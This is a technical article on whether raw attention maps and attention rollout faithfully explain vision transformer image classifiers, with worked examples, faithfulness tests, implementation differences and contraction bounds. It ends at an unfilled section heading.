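# Attention rollout and raw attention as explanations of transformer image classifiers: how well they locate objects and track what drives the decision

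## Vision transformers, attention heatmaps and the two questions asked of them

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares and mixing information between them over a series of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted the design from language processing, where the units are words or parts of words. Each layer computes attention weights, which set how much information each square takes from each of the others. Researchers often lay these weights over the picture as a heatmap and present the bright areas as what the classifier "looked at".

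The two main kinds of attention heatmap are raw attention maps, which show the weights of one layer, usually the last, and attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of all layers together. Both are attribution maps, meaning heatmaps that score each part of an image for its importance to the output. People ask whether an attribution map falls on the object and whether it marks the evidence that changes the classifier's output. These two questions can have different answers, and a study that answers one often doesn't answer the other.

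### One photograph through twelve layers

ViT-Base is the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues described. With patches 16 pixels on a side, it divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A learned matrix maps these numbers to a vector, also of length 768, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The sum is a patch token. The model places one more token in front of the 196 patch tokens, the CLS token (for "class"), which gathers information from the patches. It belongs to no part of the image and starts out identical for every picture.

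The 197 tokens then pass through twelve layers with the same structure. Each layer begins with self-attention. Learned matrices turn every token into three shorter vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. To find how much token i should draw on token j, the model takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and divides it by 8, the square root of 64. This gives token i one score for each of the 197 tokens, including itself. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which produces positive weights that sum to one. With only three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

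Stacked together, the 197 rows form the attention matrix,

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √64),

where Q and K hold all the queries and keys. The model multiplies A by the matrix of values, so each token receives a weighted average of the value vectors of all tokens.

Each layer of ViT-Base runs this procedure twelve times in parallel, each time with different learned matrices. Each run is called a head. Another matrix combines the twelve results into one vector of 768 numbers per token. In the low layers, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found some heads that spread their weight over most of the image and others that kept it close to the patch in question. Twelve heads in each of twelve layers produce 144 attention matrices for a single photograph, or about 5.6 million weights. A heatmap has only 196 cells, so drawing one requires discarding or averaging nearly all of these weights.

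The output of self-attention does not replace the token. The model adds it to the token's old vector, and this addition is the skip connection. Next comes a feed-forward layer, a small two-stage network that processes each token on its own, followed by another addition. If z stands for the tokens and LN for a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a steady range, one layer computes

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))
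z″ = z′ + FeedForward(LN(z′)).

Neither the skip connection nor the feed-forward layer appears anywhere in the attention matrix.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token and ignores the 196 patch tokens. A linear layer turns the CLS token's final vector into one score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Since attention is the only step that moves information between tokens, anything in the photograph that affects the answer must have reached the CLS token through attention weights in one or more layers, either directly or by way of other patches.

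### Why people took attention for an explanation

That makes the CLS token's row of the attention matrix tempting to plot. To make a raw attention map, researchers take this row from the final layer, average it over the heads, drop the CLS token's weight on itself, arrange the other 196 weights in a 14 by 14 grid, and stretch the grid to the size of the photograph. The map takes almost no extra computation because the model already computes these weights when it classifies the image.

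The weights also sum to one, so they are easily read as shares of the reason for an answer. If the patches on a boat's hull receive 0.6 of the total, the hull seems to be 60 per cent of the reason. This habit came from language processing. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, noted that researchers often presented attention, at least implicitly, as the relative importance of the inputs. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) traced the practice to the fact that attention gives a distribution over inputs. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, added that the maps are of interest because they are part of the transformer's own decision process. Dosovitskiy and colleagues printed rollout maps of their model and concluded from them that it attends to regions relevant for classification.

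The way attention is computed does not fully justify this reading. Each row of softmax weights sums to one even if nothing in the image bears on the class. Each weight also multiplies a value vector, but does not indicate how large that vector is or which class it favours. Both of the 2019 language papers compared attention weights with other measures of importance and found the weights to be a poor guide. In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2021), Chefer, Gur and Wolf granted that the reading is intuitive but called it "myopic" to reduce a head to its attention scores. These points do not establish how badly the maps perform on images, which has to be tested by experiment.

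The methods that compete with attention in those experiments all take more computation than attention. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the most familiar one for convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over the image. It measures how strongly a chosen class score responds to each of the network's internal feature maps, then adds up the maps, weighted by those responses. A vision transformer has no such feature maps, so anyone applying Grad-CAM to one has to choose a substitute. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, most of which don't fully describe how. Two results labelled "Grad-CAM" may therefore come from different procedures.

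Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs so that the pixels' shares add up to the original score. RISE, which doesn't use the network's internals, runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high. The Shapley value of a patch, an idea from game theory, is the average change in the output when that patch is added to a set of other patches, taken over all possible sets. An image with 196 patches has too many sets to compute this exactly, so Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, trained a second transformer to estimate it.

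### A boat and the water under it

Localisation is how closely a map matches the object or region that people have marked. Faithfulness is how closely a map's scores match the effect of each region on the model's output. A good map does well on both if the classifier recognises a boat by its hull, but if the classifier relies on the water instead, a faithful map highlights the water and so localises the boat poorly.

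*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with twenty classes of object. One was a convolutional network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises local image patterns statistically and applies a linear rule to the summary. Their average precision on boats was similar, at 77 and 71 per cent. Layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network relied on the outline of the boat, while the Fisher vector model relied mostly on water at the bottom of the picture. When both were tested on a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the network still found evidence for "boat" in the outline of the wreck, but the Fisher vector model classified it as "aeroplane".

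Neither of these models is a transformer, but a transformer could learn the same shortcut. If its attention heatmap highlighted the hull, the map would match a hand-drawn outline of the boat, so it would localise well. It would also be unfaithful, because the model would still predict "boat" with the hull covered but not with the water covered. A heatmap highlighting the water would describe the model correctly but fail any comparison with the hand-drawn outline. For a different classifier that did use the boat's outline, the hull map would be faithful on the same photograph, so nobody can judge faithfulness from the photograph and heatmap alone.

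Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used this argument against scoring maps by their overlap with human-drawn boxes. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, this scoring penalises a map that correctly highlights the road. The reverse error, rewarding a map that highlights the object when the network relies on something else, probably does more harm in practice. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) pointed out that a classifier that recognises boats by the water will fail on a boat on a trailer, and a user who had seen only a highlighted hull would have had no warning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separated faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and argued that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In medical imaging, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) observed in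 *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that a heatmap can highlight a lesion even though changes to that region hardly affect the prediction.

A classifier that relies on the boat may use only part of it. If the bow is enough to decide the label, a faithful map may cover only a few patches and overlap poorly with the boat's full outline, whereas localisation tests give higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. Chefer and colleagues noted that researchers have never agreed on whether a map should show the whole object or only the sparse spots that decide the label.

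### The deletion and insertion tests

Researchers measure faithfulness by changing the image and observing how the model's output changes. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two most widely used procedures. One of them, the deletion test, removes regions of the image in order from the highest score in the map to the lowest and records the probability of the class after each step. If the model relies on the regions the map scores highest, the probability falls early. A smaller area under the resulting curve therefore indicates a more faithful map.

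In an invented example, the water-reliant classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.90 on the intact photograph and 0.05 after all the patches are removed.

| Patches removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the water | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.225 |
| Random map | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.415 |
| Map on the hull | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.545 |

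The area is the sum of the averages of each pair of neighbouring probabilities, each multiplied by the step width of 0.2. The hull map does worse than random scores here because it leaves the water in place until late, whereas a random order removes some water at every step.

The insertion test instead starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds regions from the highest score to the lowest. The probability should therefore rise early, and a larger area under its curve is better.

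The details vary between studies. Chefer and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy instead of the probability of one class, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They measured the area under the curve only between 10 and 90 per cent removed. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the lowest-scored parts first. Accuracy should then fall slowly, so a larger area is better. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes the 196 patches one at a time in both orders and subtracts the highest-first area from the lowest-first area.

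When an experimenter removes a region of an image, a fill value replaces it, such as black, the mean colour or a blur. Transformers also allow attention masking, which Covert and colleagues used. Before the softmax, the experimenter sets every attention score that points to the removed patch to a very large negative number. The exponential of that number is practically zero, so no token draws on the patch. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that different fill values put different methods at the top of the deletion ranking.

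The area also depends on the model and the images, so a score is usually compared with a random baseline, a map of random scores that any informative map should beat. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), attribution maps for a vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.216 on 2,000 images, compared with 0.394 for random maps. Their insertion area was 0.599, and that of the random maps was again 0.394. The two random figures match, as expected, because halfway through either test a random order leaves a random half of the image in place.

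The random baseline varies widely between set-ups. Poolpol and colleagues found that random maps for their breast MRI classifier had a deletion area of 0.355 with black as the fill value and 0.512 with attention masking. A method with an area of 0.40 would be worse than random under black fill and much better than random under masking, on the same model and scans. Covert and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their classifier to cope with missing patches, measured 0.951 for random maps on a set of only ten ImageNet classes. Deletion areas from different studies are comparable only if the model, images and removal method are the same.

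## How raw attention and rollout maps are computed

### Raw attention, step by step

Averaging the attention matrices of the twelve heads in one ViT-Base layer gives a single matrix A, whose rows still sum to one. If the CLS token is numbered 0 and the patches 1 to 196, the score of patch j is A[0, j], the attention weight from the CLS token to that patch, averaged over the heads.

The map omits A[0, 0], the CLS token's weight on itself, so the 196 patch scores sum to less than one. If that weight is 0.3, the patch scores sum to 0.7. Some models have additional tokens before the patches, and the map must omit those too so that the scores fit the grid.

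The patches run row by row from the top left, so the first 14 scores form the top row of the grid. Chefer and colleagues enlarged the grid with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores into smooth gradients. *SkipPLUS* (Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2024) used nearest-neighbour enlargement, which gives each patch one flat colour. Both methods start from the same 196 scores, so the bilinear map contains no extra detail, although it looks more precise and its soft contours can seem to follow an object's edge.

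Most programs also rescale the scores before colouring them. For example, a viewer on Hugging Face draws attention maps for the image models in the timm library. For raw attention, it subtracts the smallest score from every score and divides by the range, so every map runs from 0 to 1. Even if the CLS token spread its weight almost evenly, giving every patch between 0.0050 and 0.0052, the heatmap would still have a bright spot and a dark one.

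### Why rollout multiplies the layers

The weights in the last layer refer to positions in the grid, but by then the token at the hull's position also contains information from other tokens, mixed in over eleven earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They wrote about language models, where the tokens stand for words, but the calculation is the same for patches.

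It begins with the skip connection. If V stands for the tokens that enter a layer, attention contributes AV and the skip connection adds V itself:

V_new = V + AV = (I + A)V.

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying by it leaves every token as it was. Each row of A sums to one and so does each row of I, which means that the rows of I + A sum to two. Halving everything turns the rows back into shares:

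Â = ½A + ½I.

Rollout assigns half of each new token to the token's own previous state and half to what it received through attention. This even split comes from the algebra, not from measuring the model. The derivation leaves out the matrices that turn tokens into values, the rescaling step and the feed-forward layer. Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because of such simplifications.

Rollout then multiplies the matrices of all layers, starting from the input:

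R₀ = I
R_ℓ = Â_ℓ R_(ℓ−1)

For twelve layers, this gives R₁₂ = Â₁₂ Â₁₁ … Â₁. The CLS row of R₁₂ replaces the CLS row of A, and the remaining steps are the same as for raw attention.

Each entry of the product is a sum over paths through the network. A patch's score is the total weight of all paths that lead from the CLS token at the top of the network down to that input patch, passing through one token in every layer between. A path's weight is the product of the shares along it. In ViT-Base about 10²⁵ paths lead to each patch, and matrix multiplication adds up their weights without listing the paths. The rows of every Â sum to one, so the rows of their product do too, according to the documentation of PyHealth, a software library for medical data. The scores are therefore shares of a whole until the map drops the CLS entry.

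Chefer and colleagues write rollout with I + A instead of Â = ½A + ½I. Since I + A is twice Â, every entry of the product over twelve layers is 2¹² = 4,096 times as large, but the order of the patches, their relative shares and the rescaled heatmap stay the same.

Neither raw attention nor rollout uses the class in its calculation, so their maps are class-agnostic. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, each method gives only one map, used to explain both "dog" and "cat". To make the map depend on the class, Chefer and colleagues still multiplied matrices across layers, but weighted the attention matrices by gradients and relevance scores.

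The 2020 formula is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applies it unchanged to a twelve-layer vision transformer that classifies maps of defects on silicon wafers. *SWAM* (2026) instead uses rollout scores as training targets for a small module that predicts which patches matter, so that the transformer can merge the others and run faster.

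### A worked example with two patches

Suppose a two-layer transformer processes an image with only two patches, one of a boat's hull and one of water. In the first layer, the CLS token's attention weights on itself, the hull and the water are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The hull and water tokens each have weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so they attend mainly to the water. In the last layer, the CLS token's weights are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1.

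Raw attention uses only the last of these rows. Without the CLS entry, the hull has 0.7 and the water has 0.1. Dividing each by their sum, 0.8, gives shares of 0.875 and 0.125.

For rollout, each row is first averaged with the matching row of the identity matrix:

| Row of Â | CLS | Hull | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, CLS token | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First layer, hull token | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
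| First layer, water token | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Last layer, CLS token | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The last layer's row then sets how much of each first-layer row goes into the result:

CLS: 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.380
Hull: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.35 × 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.375
Water: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.245

Without the CLS entry, the hull's share is 0.60 and the water's is 0.40.

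The two maps differ so much because, after the first layer, 40 per cent of the hull token comes from the water. Raw attention assigns all of the CLS token's weight on the hull position to the hull, whereas rollout assigns part of it to the water. Of the water's 0.245, the largest part, 0.14, comes through the hull token. Another 0.06 reached the CLS token in the first layer, which raw attention on the last layer does not include.

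The skip connection affects the result just as much. Multiplying the original attention matrices without adding the identity gives 0.12 for the CLS token, 0.20 for the hull and 0.68 for the water. The water then has 0.77 of the two patches' total, and the order of the patches is reversed. According to Mehri and colleagues, some versions of rollout leave out the identity term or skip the step that makes the rows sum to one. Skipping that step is harmless if it only doubles every matrix, as in the formula of Chefer and colleagues, but omitting the identity can change which patch scores highest.

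### The original tests, on sentences

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on text. Their main model was a transformer with six layers and eight heads that took the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not the nearer "cabinets". The model had a CLS token, as a vision transformer does, and was right 96 per cent of the time.

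To find out which words mattered, they replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared these effects with the attention scores by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The averages over 2,000 sentences were as follows, with rollout and attention flow (an alternative from the same paper) computed from the input up to the layer shown:

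| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, where people usually read raw attention, rollout did far better than raw attention (0.71 against 0.29). But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, so most of rollout's advantage for this model would have disappeared if the comparison had used that layer. A likely reason for the high first-layer score is that the tokens have not yet mixed at that point, so a weight on a position is a weight on a word.

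In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the added identity matrix. For the CLS row, this halves the weight of every word without changing their order, and raises the CLS token's weight on itself. The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in the first column therefore probably comes from the CLS token's own entry, which the ranking seems to have included. An image heatmap omits that entry, so a rollout over one layer would look identical to raw attention.

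The gap between rollout and raw attention was smaller when Abnar and Zuidema compared the maps with gradients instead of word removal. At the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.54 for rollout and 0.46 for raw attention, and raw attention at the first layer reached 0.53. The gap was smaller still in their second model, DistilBERT, a compact language model that they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Its last-layer correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, averaged over 100 sentences with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between sentences, so neither map was closely related to the gradients.

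I would read these results only as a good reason to try rollout on images. The strong figures come from one small model and a task in which a single noun usually determines the answer. Chefer and colleagues also objected that the paper compared rollout only with raw attention, not with any established attribution method.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices Â but treats their entries as the capacities of pipes that connect each token to every token in the layer below. A patch's score is the largest amount that could flow from the CLS token at the top to that patch at the bottom, if no pipe carries more than its capacity and every token in between passes on exactly what it receives. Standard maximum-flow algorithms compute this score.

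The narrowest pipe on a path limits its flow, whereas rollout multiplies all the shares along the path. In the boat example, the flow to the hull is 0.30 through the CLS token, 0.35 through the hull token and 0.05 through the water token, for a total of 0.70. The flow to the water is 0.10 + 0.35 + 0.05 = 0.50. Dividing each flow by their sum gives shares of 0.58 and 0.42, close to rollout's 0.60 and 0.40. The flows add up to more than one because the algorithm computes each patch's maximum separately, as if no other patch used the pipes.

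In networks with more layers, paths overlap, and attention flow needs a lot of computation to ensure that their combined flow doesn't exceed the capacity of a shared connection. According to Abnar and Zuidema, with d layers and n tokens, computation grows with d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for attention flow. For the 12 layers and 197 tokens of ViT-Base, the second expression is about 466,000 times the first. These are growth rates, not running times, but they explain why Chefer and colleagues left attention flow out of their experiments.

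Attention flow's results on text were similar to rollout's or somewhat better. Abnar and Zuidema found that it spread weight more evenly over the important words than rollout did, and at the last layer its correlation with gradients was 0.61, compared with 0.54 for rollout. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) extends the method by allowing capacities other than plain attention weights. Its network has a node for every token at every level, plus a common source and a common target, which for ViT-Base would come to 2,563 nodes per image. In studies of image classifiers, "attention maps" almost always means raw attention or rollout, and little of the evidence on images concerns attention flow.

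### Which layer is "raw"?

According to Mehri and colleagues, most early work took raw attention from the last layer. Chefer and colleagues did too, but they call this layer "block 1" because they number a network's blocks, meaning its layers, from the output backwards. In ordinary numbering it would be layer 12.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* that they take raw attention from the first layer, citing Chefer and colleagues for the observation that it is more faithful there than in deeper layers. This seems to be nearly the reverse of what that paper reported. When Chefer and colleagues restricted their own gradient-based method to a single block, the block nearest the output matched object outlines with an overlap score of 59.9 per cent, against 39.1 for a block near the input.

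It is unclear which layer Hu and colleagues used. They also state that they based each method on its official code, so their raw attention scores may come from the last layer after all. Readers can't combine the two papers' raw attention scores until they know which layer was used. In the sentence experiment, the choice between first and last layer changed the correlation from 0.69 to 0.29, and the same layer may not work better in an image model.

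### Other settings that change the map

Rollout has no such ambiguity about the layer, but programs called rollout differ in other ways. Many of these differences go back to vit-explain, a program that adapted rollout to vision transformers. Its notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, acknowledge that the original method averages the heads, but recommend taking the minimum over the heads, or the maximum combined with discarding low weights, because this appears to work better in practice. The only evidence they give is example pictures.

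If one head gives a patch a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0, the mean is 0.3, the maximum 0.6 and the minimum 0. The minimum keeps only the attention that all heads share. The choice among the three also changes how much of itself each token keeps through the skip connection. The program halves the combined weights, adds half the identity and rescales each row to sum to one. If the minima in a row add up to 0.4 instead of one, the identity term makes up 0.5 / 0.7 = 71 per cent of the row instead of 50. If the maxima add up to 2.5, it makes up 29 per cent.

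Discarding applies to the averaged matrix as a whole, not to each row separately. In ViT-Base, each layer's matrix has 197 × 197 = 38,809 entries, and a discard ratio of 0.9 sets the lowest 90 per cent to zero, leaving about 3,900. Some tokens may lose all their weights. Their rows then contain only the identity term, as if attention had not changed them in that layer. The resulting heatmap usually looks cleaner because weak background scores disappear, but this is not evidence that it is more faithful.

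Some software now uses these settings by default. OpenXAI Project's *AttentionRollout*, part of a library of explanation methods, cites Abnar and Zuidema's paper as its reference, but by default it takes the minimum over heads and discards 90 per cent of the weights. The Hugging Face viewer averages the heads by default but also discards 90 per cent of the weights. Anyone who reports "attention rollout" results from either program's default settings has tested a different method from the one Abnar and Zuidema published in 2020.

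The code also differs in smaller ways. The Hugging Face viewer tries to make each row sum to one after discarding, but it mistakenly divides each column by the total of the row with the same number. This has no effect when all row totals equal one, as they do for averaged heads with nothing discarded, but at the viewer's default settings the totals differ and the error changes the scores. OpenXAI Project divides the rows correctly, but it multiplies each new matrix onto the right of the product. Because Â₁Â₂ and Â₂Â₁ are generally different, this matches the original formula only if the layers arrive in order from last to first.

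InterpretDL, another library, averages the heads and lets the user choose the layer at which the product starts. A later start leaves out the mixing in the layers before it, and starting at the last layer gives the raw attention map. The same image can therefore produce a different map for each starting layer.

*GMAR* (2025) objects that averaging the heads treats them all as equally important, and proposes weighting them by gradients instead. Mehri and colleagues treat rollout as a general rule for combining layers that works with any method that produces a table of token-to-token scores. Many later methods use rollout this way and differ only in which tables they multiply.

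### Why rollout does not fit Swin

Rollout relies on two features of the standard vision transformer. The same tokens pass through every layer, so all the attention matrices are the same size, and one of those tokens, the CLS token, feeds the classifier. The model in *Swin Transformer* (2021) has neither. It computes attention only within small square windows of the image and shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, it also merges each group of 2 by 2 neighbouring tokens into one.

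For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, such a model starts with 56 by 56 = 3,136 tokens and reduces them to 784, 196 and then 49. With windows of 7 by 7 tokens, each attention matrix has 49 rows and columns and covers only one window, so it can't represent the whole layer. Layers in different stages also have different numbers of tokens. OpenXAI Project's program checks that all attention matrices have the same size and would stop here. The classifier averages the final tokens, so there is also no CLS row to read at the end.

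Jia and colleagues gave these reasons for not applying rollout to Swin, and used Grad-CAM for it instead. Rollout could be adapted to Swin by placing the matrices of all windows in one large matrix with zeros between windows, adding a further matrix for each merging step, and starting from the average of the final tokens. But the merging step joins the vectors of four tokens and applies a learned matrix to them, so giving each token a quarter of the credit would be another assumption, in addition to the even split at the skip connection. Hu and colleagues report rollout scores for Swin and two standard transformers but describe only the usual product of layers, so it's hard to know what the Swin scores measure.

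## What the mathematics says attention weights can and cannot show

Attention weights are only part of the computation, even in a standard vision transformer, where rollout needs no adapting. Raw attention and rollout both leave out which class is being explained, the sign of each contribution, the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Rollout also fixes the skip connection's share at one half. Small examples show how each of these simplifications can make a heatmap highlight the wrong patches.

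### What the maps leave out

Raw attention and rollout maps are class-agnostic because the classes differ only in the final linear layer, which takes the dot product of the CLS token's final vector with a learned vector for each class. Swapping the vectors for "cat" and "dog" would make the model call a cat a dog but leave both maps unchanged. Starting from a class score does not always fix this. Chefer and colleagues observed that many gradient methods produce much the same map for every class.

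Softmax attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a patch counts for or against a class. Suppose a hull adds 3 to the score for "boat", a set of wheels subtracts 3, and both have an attention weight of 0.4. The two contributions cancel, but both patches look equally bright on the attention map. Covering the wheels would raise the score for "boat", which the map doesn't show. Rollout adds up such contributions along its paths, so a token can get a high score from effects that should have cancelled, as Chefer and colleagues point out.

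**The value vectors.** Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, wrote the output of one attention head for token i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j),

where α_ij is the attention weight on token j and f(x_j) is that token's vector after the head's value and output matrices have transformed it. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. A map of the weights ranks these two tokens in the wrong order.

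They measured how much this matters in BERT, a language model with twelve layers of twelve heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The length of f(x) typically varied by about 22 per cent around its mean. For the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that heads that put more weight on it tended to collect shorter vectors. This is probably because a head with nothing useful to gather can put its weight on a token that adds almost nothing. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the worst distortion affected special tokens and punctuation. Vision transformers have no punctuation, but some develop background tokens that attract heavy attention.

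Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector would solve only part of the problem, because a long vector may point away from the class in question or in a direction that affects no class.

Feed-forward layers can't bring in information from another patch, but they can amplify, erase or combine what attention has already brought. For example, a unit might compute max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if the hull is visible, b is 1 if the mast is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 when both are visible and 0 otherwise, so covering either one removes the whole signal. But if the attention weights on the hull and mast were 0.6 and 0.1, the attention map would make the hull look six times as important.

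**The skip connection.** Rollout assumes that half of each new token comes from its own previous state. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, tested this assumption by splitting each token's new vector into a part from the other tokens and a part from the token itself. They divided the length of the first part by the sum of both lengths:

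| Share that comes from other tokens | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Rollout's half-and-half rule | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Measured, with values, skip connection and rescaling | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The half-and-half rule was much closer than attention alone but still overstated the mixing by a factor of two and a half to three. No other fixed share would fit well either, because the measured share in BERT-base ranged from 1.3 to 61.3 per cent between tokens and layers. The share also varied with model size, from 37 per cent in the smallest BERT to 15 per cent in BERT-large, so it has to be measured for each model. These figures may not carry over to images, since BERT rescales its tokens after the skip connection and ViT-Base rescales them before attention.

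### How rollout contracts with depth

The assumed half has a further effect that grows with every layer. As rollout multiplies more matrices, the rows of the product become more alike, which mathematicians call contraction. The simplest case is a model in which every token attends equally to all 197 tokens in every layer. Its attention matrix U has 1/197 in every cell. Averaging an average changes nothing, so U × U = U, and two layers of rollout give

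(½I + ½U)² = ¼I + ½U + ¼U = ¼I + ¾U.

For L layers the result is

R_L = 2⁻ᴸ I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ) U.

After twelve layers, only 1/4,096 of the identity remains. Each row gives its own token a weight of 0.00532 and every other token 0.00507. All patches have equal weight in the CLS row, as they should when attention is uniform across them. But the row for a corner patch is almost the same as the CLS row, so the map barely depends on which token it is supposed to explain.

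Rollout's final step uses the CLS token's last-layer weights to average the rows of the product of all earlier layers. If those rows are already nearly identical, every weighted average of them is nearly the same. The last layer, which raw attention displays, then has almost no influence on the rollout map, and the early layers determine it.

How fast a model reaches this point depends heavily on the skip connection's share. If each token kept 81 per cent of itself per layer, roughly the measured average for BERT-base, the identity's share after twelve layers of uniform attention would be about 8 per cent, more than 300 times what rollout leaves. The comparison is rough because vector lengths don't multiply as neatly as shares, but it suggests that rollout can blend tokens that the model keeps separate.

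Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, worked out when contraction must happen. They measure it with the Dobrushin coefficient κ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows have no overlap. In the two-patch boat example, the first-layer rows for the CLS token and the water token are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.90). Their absolute differences are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.80, which sum to 1.60, so κ = 0.80.

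Their main theorem holds for any rollout matrix, whatever the model or the data. If d is the number of tokens, no row differs from the average row by more than 2κ(d − 1)/d in total. A small κ therefore means that a single list of scores describes every row. A separate bound covers depth:

κ(R) ≤ ½(1 + κ(A₁)) × ½(1 + κ(A₂)) × … × ½(1 + κ(A_L)).

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every κ(A) is below 1, and so is every factor. The product still might not approach zero, because the factors could get closer and closer to 1 in deeper layers. Proving decay therefore requires a single ceiling below 1 that holds for all layers. If every κ(A) is at most 0.5, the bound falls to 0.03 after twelve layers, but if every κ(A) is only known to be at most 0.95, the bound is still 0.74. Because the identity makes up half of every matrix, a single layer also can't shrink the differences between rows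 by much more than half.

The experiments in the paper used no images. Biccari and colleagues trained transformers to predict a person's age from 72 blood and metabolic measurements, with one token per measurement, and computed κ for the rollout matrix averaged over the test set:

| Layers | 3 | 7 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured κ | 0.17 | 0.012 | 0.00076 | 0.0000015 |
| κ under uniform attention, 2⁻ᴸ | 0.125 | 0.0078 | 0.00049 | 0.00000095 |

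The measured values stay within about 1.6 times those of uniform attention, so the built-in half seems to determine most of the contraction rate. Averaging over many people can only make rows look more alike, so contraction for a single person may be weaker. The models themselves performed about equally well at every depth from 3 to 20 layers, explaining 68 to 70 per cent of the variance in age.

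Rows can be equal without being uniform. For example, κ is also 0 when every token gives all its weight to the same patch. In the trained age models, the common row was clearly less even than in untrained ones, so training did change the scores. How this change relates to the prediction is less clear. The six highest-ranked measurements overlapped by 50 to 78 per cent with the top six from a gradient-based attribution method, but the two rankings of all 72 measurements were almost uncorrelated. These results come from one group of patients and three training runs per depth.

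The theorem applies to vision transformers, but the contraction speed measured in the age models does not carry over. Some heads in a vision transformer's lower layers attend mostly to patches near the one being updated. Patches far apart therefore have very different rows in A, which pushes κ(A) towards 1 and could make contraction much slower.

### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

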